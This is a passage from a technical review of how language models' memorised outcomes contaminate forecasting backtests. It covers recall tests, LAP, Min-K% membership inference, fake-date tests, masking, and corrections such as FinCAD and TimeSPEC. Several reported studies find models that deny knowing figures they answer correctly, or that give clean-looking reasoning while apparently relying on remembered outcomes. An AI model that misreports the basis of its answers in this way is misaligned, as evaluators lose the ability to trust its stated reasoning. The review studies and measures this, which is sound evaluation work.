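|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 17 |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 17 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points | 6 |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% | 292 |
| Meta, month-end share price | 0.37% | 29.60% | 5 |

The most striking result was for the monthly change in US payrolls, which varies too much for anyone to guess precisely. GPT-4o's average error rounded to 0.00% over the last 108 months before the cutoff, but was 97% over the next 17 months. After the cutoff, nearly all of the model's S&P 500 answers were too low, probably because it kept giving levels from the end of its training data while the index rose.

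Some of the samples from after the cutoff are very small. GPT-4o got the direction of GDP growth right in every quarter tested after its cutoff, but there were at most six. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat these later results as descriptive rather than as formal tests.

Recall was much better for famous companies than for obscure ones. Between 2014 and September 2023, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. The answers matched the direction of the real price change 80% of the time for the largest companies, compared with 49% for the smallest.

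Over the stocks' full histories, the errors were 36% for Apple and 27% for Microsoft, which looks like poor recall. Some of the error could come from stock splits, since many databases restate old prices after a split and the model may have memorized the restated ones. A split would also explain why GPT-4o's prices for Nvidia after the cutoff were 436% too high on average. Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, which was also after the cutoff. An evaluator therefore has to check which version of a figure was likely in the training data before counting the model's answer as wrong.

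### Why the prompt should contain no evidence

In a second version of the test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave the model the two previous prices. Its average error for Apple fell from 36% to 6%, which they take as a sign that the first version had understated the model's memory. But repeating the previous month's price would also give a small error, and after the cutoff, when recall was impossible, the model's error for Apple with this context was only 4%.

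Directional accuracy has the same problem. Across companies of all sizes, GPT-4o with context got the direction right 74–76% of the time before its cutoff and 72–76% of the time after it. The model couldn't have remembered outcomes from after its cutoff, so its similar accuracy before the cutoff isn't good evidence of memory. Without context, its accuracy for the largest companies fell from 61% before the cutoff to 46% after it.

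Undated text can also trigger recall. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o about nine front-page headlines from a single day's Wall Street Journal, it named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time. For headlines from after its training cutoff, it did so 21% and 8% of the time. A model that reads old news in a backtest can therefore often work out the date, even if the prompt doesn't give it.

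A model that fails a recall test may still know the outcome, because a different wording or clue could prompt the model to recall it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. They regard a positive result as conclusive, which is reasonable when a model reproduces a long run of exact payroll figures. But a single correct "up" or "down" is weak evidence, because a guess would be right about half the time.

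### Lookahead Propensity and the Kodak example

A model may know an outcome without using it in a forecast. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests for both the knowledge and its use by combining a recall question with the forecast.

A headline from July 28, 2020, reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. When asked whether this was good, bad or neutral for the share price in the short term, Llama 3.3 70B answered "good" with full confidence. The next day, the shares kept rising so fast that trading was halted 20 times. The model might have reasoned that the loan would help Kodak, or it might have remembered the rally.

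The recall question leaves out the headline. It gives only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asks whether the shares closed up or down from the day before. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Gao and colleagues read off the probability of each word and define the *Lookahead Propensity*, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

This value is close to 1 when the model recalls an outcome with high confidence and close to 0 when it would answer "unknown". For Kodak, the probability of "up" was about 0.9999. The method needs the probabilities of the model's first output token, which open models and some commercial services provide.

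LAP measures how readily a model answers, not whether its answer is right, so Gao and colleagues checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted the day's return. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a move from P(down) = 1 to P(up) = 1 was associated with a return about 0.6 percentage points higher. They detected no relationship in the other half.

This is evidence of some memory, but not much. Daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so a model that remembered the direction of every return would have shown a gap of several points. The observed gap was smaller, so many of the confident answers must have been wrong.

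### From recall to the forecast

To see whether memory reaches the forecasts, Gao and colleagues score each headline answer as +1 for good, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad, and estimate

return = β₁ score + β₂ LAP + β₃ (score × LAP) + firm and date effects + error.

The third term is an *interaction*, which lets the effect of the score depend on LAP. A one-step rise in the score raises the predicted return by β₁ + β₃ × LAP. A positive β₃ means the model's headline forecasts predict returns better on the days it appears to have memorized.

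The argument that this indicates leakage starts from a simple model of the forecast:

forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise.

The surprise is the unpredictable part of the return. L is how much the model remembers about that company on that day, and γ is how much of this memory gets into the forecast. LAP is the stand-in for L. If γ is zero, the forecast should track returns equally well at every level of L, and β₃ should be zero. If γ is positive, the forecast contains more of the surprise when L is high, so it tracks returns more closely.

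Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. For the earnings calls, the model read the start of each call and predicted the company's capital spending on a five-step scale from −1 to +1. In the table, capital spending is measured two quarters after the call, as a percentage of the company's assets.

| | Next-day return | Capital spending |
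|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising the score by 1 | 0.21 points (t = 12.18) | 0.55 points (t = 16.69) |
| Interaction, β₃ | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Increase in the score's effect per standard deviation of LAP | 0.067 points | 0.065 points |
| Interaction after the cutoff | t = 1.06 | t = 1.35 |

For returns, a one-step increase in the score is associated with a gain of 0.141 points when LAP is 0 and 0.303 points when LAP is 1, so the forecasts are about twice as informative when LAP indicates certain recall of the day. The capital-spending result is more fragile because its t-statistic barely passes the usual threshold and only 2.1% of the observations had a LAP above 0.5.

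Market volatility could also explain the returns result. In the theory, the honest forecast is the expected return itself, but the application uses a three-step score, and a "good" headline may go with a small gain on a quiet day and a large one on a turbulent day. Average LAP peaked in 2020, when markets were unusually volatile. If the model is more likely to answer about turbulent days, β₃ could be positive without any leakage. Gao and colleagues show that β₃ hardly changes when they control for the model's confidence in its reading of the headline, but that confidence does not measure volatility. Dividing each return by the share's recent volatility would be a more direct check.

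The interaction is no longer significant in either test after the cutoff, but this is weak support because LAP was almost exactly zero for every observation in that period. It never reached 0.0001 across 7,806 recall questions about 2024. A regression can't estimate how an effect changes with LAP when LAP barely changes, so the interaction would probably have been insignificant whatever had caused it before the cutoff.

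The collapse in LAP is better evidence that the recall question detects something the model learned in training. The headline score on its own still predicted returns in 2024, with an effect of 0.44 points per step, about double the earlier figure. So the model could draw useful information from headlines without remembering what happened next. Comparing only the score's effect before and after the cutoff would have shown no sign of leakage.

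### When a model denies what it knows

LAP treats "unknown" as a sign that the model does not remember the outcome. But in Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 often denied knowing figures that it got right, and Llama 3.3, the model used for the LAP results, claimed to know figures from a period in which it did no better than chance.

If these errors were random, they would make remembered and forgotten days harder to tell apart and pull β₃ towards zero, so the test could miss real leakage. Refusals can also mislead testers in numerical tests. GPT-4o gave no usable price for 36% of the questions about the smallest companies before its cutoff, but for 3% when the prompt included the two previous prices. A tester who looked only at refusals would conclude that the model knew far less without those prices in the prompt than with them.

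Removing the "unknown" option avoids this problem because a model with a faint memory of the outcome then has to use it. But a model with no memory of the outcome also has to answer, and its guesses may be better than chance.

### What a model without memory would score

For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, Arunkumar and colleagues asked the model whether the first official growth estimate was above or below 2%, with no "unknown" option. They ranked the quarters using the probabilities of "above" and "below" instead of counting right answers.

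They scored each ranking by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter ranks above a randomly chosen weak one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

For comparison, they sent each question to a yearly version of ChronoGPT that was trained before the outcome and so could not recall it. They also tested individual versions on all the questions.

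| Model | AUC, all 100 quarters | AUC, 2012–2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, latest version from before the outcome | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2011 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 |

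Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models that can't know the outcomes still reach an AUC of up to 0.64, so chance is the wrong baseline. However, the 0.64 came from the version trained on text to 2011, which could have seen nearly half of the 100 outcomes. It scored 0.60 on the later quarters. Other versions scored higher on outcomes after their cutoffs, with 0.66 for the 2015 version on 37 quarters and 0.70 for the 2019 version on 21. These samples are small, but they support the conclusion. A model can learn a general link between certain dates and strong growth that may happen to hold in later years.

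Six of the seven modern models scored significantly higher than the memory-free reference after correcting for seven comparisons. The calculation resampled whole years rather than single quarters because good and bad quarters tend to come in runs.

That reference may be too easy to beat. It switches to a new version every January, and if one version predicts "above" more readily than the next, the ranking across years gets worse for reasons unrelated to memory. Using the 2011 version throughout avoids this problem, and that version predates the outcomes from 2012 onwards. It scores 0.60 on those quarters, and the modern models score from 0.04 lower to 0.17 higher. Six of the seven still beat it, but with only about 50 quarters, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

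None of the modern models significantly beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction. This doesn't rule out recall in the modern models, because that version's training text covers nearly all the outcomes, so it could recall them as well. The data can't establish whether the larger models remember more than this small one.

The memories also seem rather coarse. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared only quarters within the same year, and removed each model's general preference for words such as "first" or "fourth", the modern models scored between 0.53 and 0.62, and none of these results was significant. The models may recall that a year was strong without recalling each quarter. But few years contained both strong and weak quarters, so the test had little chance of detecting finer memories. A model that can recall growth on request also does not necessarily use that memory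 in a forecast. When the same models forecast growth from Federal Reserve documents, any benefit from memory was too small to detect.

A second set of questions shows that a model can beat chance without recalling the outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the dates of 74 changes in the Fed's interest rate and asked whether each was a rise or a cut. DatedGPT reached an AUC of 0.79 on the 31 changes it was asked about, using only versions trained before each change. Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.95, but that score may not reflect recall alone. The researchers could not work out how DatedGPT did so well, and they drew no conclusion about memory from these questions.

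An evaluator can use the same method for almost any outcome with a known date. The memory-free model has to answer the same questions as the tested model, because how far it beats chance varies between question sets. The comparison is much less informative for a single outcome. In that case, an exact figure that the memory-free model cannot produce is better evidence of recall than a correct choice between two options.

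### Guessing whether a model has read the text

Testers can use *membership inference* to guess whether a model has seen a particular text, rather than asking the model about the outcome. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used score for this called Min-K%. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

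The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and keeps only the K% with the lowest probabilities. If S is this set and |S| is the number of tokens in it, then

Min-K% = (1/|S|) × sum over the tokens in S of log p(token | earlier tokens).

Shi and colleagues found that K = 20 worked best. With this setting, the score for a ten-token headline uses the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.91. If training on the headline raises them to 0.05 and 0.20, the score rises to −2.30. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data.

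On Shi and colleagues' benchmark, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 for telling seen from unseen text. But the seen texts were Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, and the unseen ones were about events from 2023 onwards, so a method that recognised only an article's period could do well. Their test on books, where the AUC reached 0.88, has the same weakness, because all the unseen books were first published in 2023.

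In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested whether Min-K%, a method for detecting training data, was picking up differences in date instead. They first used it to distinguish Wikipedia articles in Pythia's public training data from held-out articles from the same period. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.517, barely better than guessing. When they replaced the held-out articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.719. Both tests used the same model and drew the training articles from the same source, so most of the apparent success came from the difference in dates.

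New articles contain new names and phrases, which a model assigns low probability to whether or not it has memorised any old article. Min-K% scores can therefore differ between old and new articles even without memorisation. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) independently reached the same conclusion. The score is especially unsuitable for backtests because the tester usually wants to compare text from before and after a cutoff.

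Checking Min-K% against the search of OLMo-2's training text gives the same result for Federal Reserve documents. Across all documents, Min-K% separated those found in the training text from those not found with an AUC of 0.77 for the smaller model. Among documents of the same type from the same year, Arunkumar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.54, not significantly better than chance.

The period a document comes from can also make the scores misleading. When Arunkumar and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens, Fed documents from before a ChronoGPT version's training cutoff usually scored as less familiar than later ones that could not have been in its training data. The Fed's language had changed over the decades, and the earliest documents were the most unusual.

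Stronger methods are expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to learn how predictable each text should be to a model that has seen it and to one that hasn't. Their attack beat chance on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few evaluators could afford to do the same for a frontier model.

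*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) tried to use membership scores to remove contaminated forecasts from trading signals and found that the scores mainly distinguished between models. It also warns that if "memorised" is defined as "dated before the model's cutoff", any combined score that includes the cutoff date can perfectly separate "memorised" forecasts from the rest without detecting any memory. The paper suggests testing the scores on versions of a single model with different cutoffs, so that differences between models can't be mistaken for memory.

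The two approaches are easy to confuse, and Gao and colleagues have used both under the name LAP. In an early draft, LAP was the Min-K% score of the forecasting prompt, converted back to a probability. They later replaced it with the date-only question. The early version's interaction with returns was 0.077 points per standard deviation, similar in size to the later one. This could mean that both versions detect memory, but both could also reflect something else, such as heavy news coverage or turbulent markets.

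### Unseen text and known outcomes

Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a model knows an outcome, because the model can learn it from other texts. A model could know about Kodak's rally from a July 29 report without having been trained on the July 28 headline. It could also have been trained on the headline but not on any account of the next day's trading.

Membership tests can miss information from a model's training data when it is worded slightly differently. Duan and colleagues took texts that Pythia had been trained on and replaced 5% of the tokens with ones of similar meaning. They then applied thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts as seen. Those thresholds flagged only 2–8% of the altered training texts, depending on the method and the source, so the altered texts were less likely to be flagged than texts the model had never been trained on.

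## Can a model be made to forecast as if it did not know the outcome?

When a model remembers an outcome, an evaluator can drop the question or try to keep the memory out of the forecast. Methods for keeping it out change the model's instructions, the text it reads, how it picks words or which claims it may rely on. The goal is to recover the honest forecast, and a worse score doesn't prove that a method did so, because the method may overcorrect. In the earlier example, leaked evidence raised the forecast from an honest 60% to 80%. A successful method would bring it back to 60%. If the method lowered it to 40% instead, the backtest would understate the model's skill.

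The most direct check would be to compare each corrected forecast with the forecast of an otherwise identical model trained only on text from before the outcome. Such models exist only at small sizes, so most studies rely on weaker evidence.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest method is to instruct the model to use only knowledge from before the as-of date. This roughly halved the mentions of COVID-19 in Sarkar and Vafa's test. A similar prompt barely changed GPT-5's accuracy on the financial facts that Qian and colleagues collected. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right for 97.6% of the quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. After its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, though this covers only a few quarters.

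Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on about 470 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 resolved before the earliest training cutoff, so their outcomes could have been in every model's training data. The rest were meant to resolve after the latest cutoff. Each model answered under four conditions, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and with or without a request to reason step by step.

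Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

Step-by-step reasoning made little further difference once the instruction was in place. The three models trained for extended reasoning still had a gap of 0.086 in Brier score, compared with 0.064 for the other six. With only three reasoning models, the larger gap could have many causes. Their written explanations did slightly better in an automated audit, which found no later information in 98.8% of them, against 98.2% for the other models, and rated 99.4% as logically consistent, against 96.7%. Nearly all the explanations in both groups appeared free of later information, so an evaluator who only read them would have missed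 the problem.

The 52% is not the share of leakage that survived the instruction, because part of the gap may come from recency or harder questions, which no instruction could remove. The design also creates some of the gap. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast everything from January 2023, at most about 16 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. It should therefore do worse on the later questions even without leakage.

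Li and colleagues made three checks. In one, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for people. But people had current news for both sets, while the models' knowledge was out of date for the later one.

The next check compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, and general ability probably doesn't either, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions after both cutoffs (0.21 against 0.23).

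Recency could still explain much of the 0.068 gap. DeepSeek's training text covered about three more months of news, which would have helped its forecasts even if that text had contained no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie's five-model test found gaps of up to 0.061 without any remembered outcomes. Li and colleagues argue that both models faced the questions at the same distance from resolution, but DeepSeek's knowledge was still more recent.

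The third check is more convincing. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.1's quarterly Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its later cutoff. Knowledge usually goes out of date gradually, so sudden jumps at two different dates suggest that the models were recalling outcomes. Instructions clearly don't prevent recall, but the 52% shouldn't be used to correct other scores.

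Better prompts may help a little. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports mixed results from telling a model to pretend that its knowledge ends at an earlier date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports better results with prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers. The gains were largest on questions where the knowledge from after the cutoff is only causally related to the answer. Forecasts are a harder test than factual answers, because what the model remembers can shift its probability estimate without appearing in its written response.

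Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that even a large fall in accuracy would not show that a model had stopped using what it knows about the outcome, since it might only be imitating a worse forecaster. A family of point-in-time models allows a better test. An evaluator could tell the 2024 version of DatedGPT to ignore everything after 2015 and compare its forecasts with those of the 2015 version. If the instruction works, the two should mostly agree, including on the questions they get wrong. A failure would be weaker evidence about frontier models, which follow instructions better than models this small.

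### The same figures with a different date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a model obeys an instruction to forecast as if it did not know the outcome. The method doesn't require knowing what the model would have forecast without that knowledge. It tests for two problems. The first is lookahead bias, in which the model uses its knowledge of what happened later. The second is *context bias*, in which the model benefits from having read detailed accounts of the period, including policy debates and medical reports that the prompt doesn't mention. The model will lack this background for dates after its release, so a backtest can overstate its future accuracy even if no outcome leaks.

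One of their prompts sets the date as May 15, 2005 and gives the current US interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A second prompt keeps the figures and the 2002 limit but changes the date to February 15, 2030. A model that used nothing from after the limit would have no information specific to 2005 or 2030, so both prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts.

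A second test moves the limit up to the forecast date, May 15, 2005. A difference in results between the real and fake dates is then evidence of context bias if the model passed the first test, or of at least one of the two biases if it failed.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models failed both tests for interest rates, inflation and growth, after a correction for testing many dates. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

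The prompt for November 2008 gave an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. With the real date, DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted a weak economy and often cited the very low interest rate as a reason. When the same figures were dated 2030, its answers described rising inflation as the bigger risk. The first explanation sounds like ordinary economic reasoning, so an evaluator who saw only that one would have had little reason to suspect recall.

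A model that fails the first test has broken the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily used the outcome. For November 2008, the limit was November 2005, so a model could fail by using information about the banking crisis that every forecaster had by then. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of responses and found few references to events after the forecast date, though such events could have influenced the responses without being mentioned.

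A model might also react to the date itself. One test of this set the limit at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the season. In most cases, these changes were much smaller than the differences between forecasts made with real and fake dates.

Passing the test would not guarantee an honest forecast either, because a model could use leaked information equally in response to both prompts. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that if a model passed, its fake-date forecast could stand in for an honest one. But that forecast would be based on only three numbers, without the knowledge that the year was 2008. It would need to be compared with a clean model's forecast from the same three numbers, and a match would show only that the method works for this very limited task.

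### Removing names and dates

Anonymisation is meant to stop the model from recognising the subject of a text. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the company names in news headlines and had GPT-3.5 classify each headline as good or bad news. During the period covered by the training text, trading on the anonymised headlines earned more than trading on the originals.

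This is the opposite of what leakage alone would produce. Glasserman and Lin explain it with a second effect, which they call *distraction*:

original return − anonymised return = lookahead bias + distraction

GPT-3.5's general impressions of a company seem to have interfered with its reading of the headline, especially for large companies. If lookahead bias can only raise returns, as the study assumes, then higher returns after masking company names mean that this distraction had lowered returns by more than the bias had raised them. Better results after masking therefore don't prove that there was no leakage.

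After the training cutoff, the difference between the two strategies was no longer significant. Glasserman and Lin infer that knowledge of later events caused most of the distraction. They may be right, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that such knowledge only helps. A smaller sample could also explain the loss of significance.

A model may recognise a company even without its name. William Mullins describes a more thorough method, *entity neutering*, in an abstract for a seminar at the University of Chile. A language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, repeating both steps until another model no longer recognises the company. When more than 500,000 news articles were processed this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no better than chance. The masked articles had the same sentiment as the originals more than 90% of the time.

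Lopez-Lira and colleagues used entity neutering on earnings calls, with much worse results. GPT-4o named the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and got the quarter and year right for 93.2% of Apple's calls. It also identified a call from the first quarter of 2018 by the furniture company Ethan Allen, where the masked text still mentioned design centers, a retail division and a recent change in tax laws. Earnings calls are long and contain many such clues.

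Masking worked better in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents. Ten leading models tried to identify 200 masked combinations of stock and date. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time. Both figures were close to what random guessing would achieve. How well masking works seems to depend heavily on the material, so each study needs its own identification test.

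A model can also use hindsight without identifying the company. An anonymized article about an airline's bookings collapsing overnight may remind it of the pandemic. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat a successful identification as conclusive but not a failed one, as with recall tests.

Masking may lower accuracy by removing evidence the model needs rather than by preventing it from recalling the outcome. Ten new stores are important news for a small chain but trivial for Walmart, and hiding the company's name removes the information needed to distinguish the two cases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept masked results only if the model still shows measurable skill on masked inputs. If it shows none, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks ability or the masking removed too much information.

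Masking can lower accuracy by hiding evidence or by blocking recall. Text from after the training cutoff can help separate the two effects, because the model can't recall those outcomes. Suppose masking lowers accuracy by 12 points on text from before the cutoff and by 7 points on text from after it. The 7 points estimate the effect of hiding evidence, which leaves 5 for blocking recall. This assumes that the names were equally informative in both periods and that masking did block recall. To show that masking makes a model forecast as if it did not know the outcome, an evaluator would also need forecasts from the original text by a model that doesn't know the outcome, since a legitimate forecast can use the company's identity.

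*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies masking during training instead. Replacing names in the training text lowered the score from 34.1 to 2.9 on questions answered from memory, but raised it from 43.1 to 48.1 on factual question answering. This method requires training a new model, so it can't correct an existing one.

### Subtracting memory from the next word

Developers can also fine-tune a model to remove information, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that an evaluator can't tell from the model's answers whether the information was removed or only suppressed. Decoding corrections leave the weights unchanged and adjust the scores the model gives to every possible next token. The model converts these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities before it produces each token. Steering instead changes the activations inside the model.

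Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to adjust a large one. They fine-tune one small model on the information to forget and the other on information to keep. At each token,

corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score),

where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability by (keep / forget)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

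Suppose there are two possible takeover targets, and the large model gives Activision a probability of 60% and the other company 40%. The forget model gives Activision 50% and the keep model gives it 10%. With α = 1, Activision gets 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 and the other company gets 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72. After rescaling, Activision's probability is about 14%. A second version of the method bans the k tokens with the highest probability under the forget model relative to the keep model.

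Merchant and Levy tested this on 41 large mergers that Google's Gemma 3 27B remembered. They set the date at the end of the year before each deal and asked the model which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. Both versions of the correction significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. General ability, as measured by MMLU, fell only slightly, from 77.9 without correction to 77.6 with the first version and 75.1 with the second.

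Some mergers are predictable, and a good analyst would name a few of the real targets, so naming fewer of them doesn't show that a model is forecasting as if it did not know the outcome. Merchant and Levy's test on a general benchmark for forgetting comes closer to showing this, because it includes a model retrained without the forgotten text. The corrected model matched the retrained one about as closely as earlier methods did, or more closely. But they chose the settings that gave the closest match, and someone running a backtest has no retrained model to guide that choice. The benchmark also tests recall of news rather than forecasts. A stronger test would fix α in advance and compare the corrected model's forecasts with those of the retrained model.

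Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, need only one model. Their method, FinCAD, runs it on two prompts. The full prompt contains the company, the date and the financial data. The memory prompt leaves out the data and adds an instruction, chosen by automated search, that gets the model to recall what happened. Then

corrected score = (1 + α) × score from full prompt − α × score from memory prompt.

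FinCAD sets α, the strength of the correction, separately for each company and date. It measures how confidently the model completes a sentence saying that the stock went up or down after that date. The correction is stronger when the model is more confident than usual for that company, provided the model's confidence varies a lot between dates. This is meant to avoid correcting for general beliefs such as "Nvidia is a strong company".

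The formula doesn't simply remove memory. Suppose the score from the full prompt is the sum of an evidence part E and a memory part M, and the memory prompt gives M alone. The corrected score is then

(1 + α)(E + M) − αM = (1 + α)E + M.

The memory part is still there in full, and the evidence part has grown. If the evidence favours selling by 1 point and memory favours buying by 1.5, the uncorrected model buys. With α = 1, the evidence counts for 2 points and the model sells, as it would have done without memory. But it favours selling by only 0.5 points, when without memory it would have done so by 1, so its confidence is still distorted. Memory cancels completely only if the memory prompt brings out more of it than the full prompt does, by a ratio that depends on α (twice as much when α = 1).

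With FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B's returns on five famous stocks from 2010 to 2020 fell by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, they rose by about 2%. A good correction should produce this pattern, but the drop alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's shares rose almost fourteenfold in the earlier period, so anything that made the model hold them less would have cut its returns. Even before correction, the model earned less on Nvidia than an investor who simply held the shares.

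The comparison of rankings is more informative. Li, Wang and Ma had 11 models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and compared the models' rankings in 2010–2020 and 2025. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.779 without correction to 0.846 with FinCAD. Anonymising the names instead lowered it to 0.547, and a stricter instruction to ignore later events lowered it to 0.482. These figures come from one fund and a single later year, and FinCAD's advantage disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

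A correction could also get the ranking right while getting every individual forecast wrong. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they have no forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes to compare with. An evaluator could create some by recording a model's forecasts before training it on invented outcomes for the same questions. Applying a successful correction to the trained model would then recover the original forecasts.

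### Checking the date of every claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie built TimeSPEC, which checks the dates of the claims behind a forecast. The model first searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with a list of supporting claims. A supervising model then dates each claim, searching for evidence when the date is unclear. If any claim is from after the limit, the system searches again, writes a new draft and checks that too. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

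These checks are needed because a date limit on the search isn't enough to prevent leakage. In *ForecastGym* (2026), Gemini reached Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.080 using date-filtered results from two search services. Both scores were better than any model or the market achieved with live evidence.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie measure leakage by the influence of each claim. They run the model on different subsets of the claims and calculate each claim's *Shapley value*, the average change in the forecast's score when that claim is added. The leaked share is then

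sum of |Shapley value| over leaked claims / sum of |Shapley value| over all claims.

They tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs. The table gives Brier scores, with the leaked share in brackets.

| Model | Date instruction only | Date-limited search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.195 (5.2%) | 0.146 (13.1%) | 0.161 (1.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.132 (2.7%) | 0.122 (8.9%) | 0.126 (1.0%) |
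| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.161 (1.0%) | 0.158 (4.7%) | 0.161 (0.8%) |

TimeSPEC removed most of the leaked claims that search had introduced and kept part of the score improvement for two of the models. But the leaked share measures only what a model writes down. With just an instruction, Claude's leaked share was 1.0%, although its training text could have contained every outcome. A low leaked share can't rule out recall, given how clean the explanations looked in Li and colleagues' study. Zhang, Chen and Stadie describe the memory as "blocked" rather than "removed".

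One example asks Qwen to rank five healthcare stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019. With only a date instruction, the model ranked them perfectly, and 55.7% of its weighted reasoning was leaked, including news of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share to zero, but the ranking still put Moderna first and scored 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random orderings average 0.5. The stated reason for Moderna's position was the company's recovery during 2019, which was public at the time. The model may have based its ranking on that public information, or it may have selected claims that supported an answer it had memorized.

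TimeSPEC can also exclude information that a forecaster could legitimately have used. It predicted that the basketball player Kevin Durant's 2019 contract would pay $29.5 million a year, but the real figure was $41.06 million. Zhang, Chen and Stadie call this error honest. But the explanation from the instruction-only version mentioned that league rules capped pay for a player with his experience at about $39.9 million, which was public before the as-of date. A forecaster who knew this and expected a star to get the maximum would have come much closer.

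Each of these errors needs its own test. To detect overshooting, an evaluator could run TimeSPEC on questions from after the training cutoff, using web pages saved before the as-of date. Neither the model nor the pages would contain the outcomes, so the date checks should barely change the forecasts. To detect hidden recall, the evaluator could give the surviving claims to a model trained only on text up to 2018. If that model also ranks Moderna first, the claims support the ranking. If it doesn't, the larger model may have relied on memory, or it may just be better at interpreting the same evidence.

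## How much did leakage raise a score?

An evaluator who can't keep recall out of a model's forecasts could instead estimate how much recall improved the score and subtract that amount. The scores alone aren't enough to make this estimate, so Zhang and Stadie also use either the date of the training cutoff or a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. They pair each with a standard method from economics.

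### A jump at the cutoff

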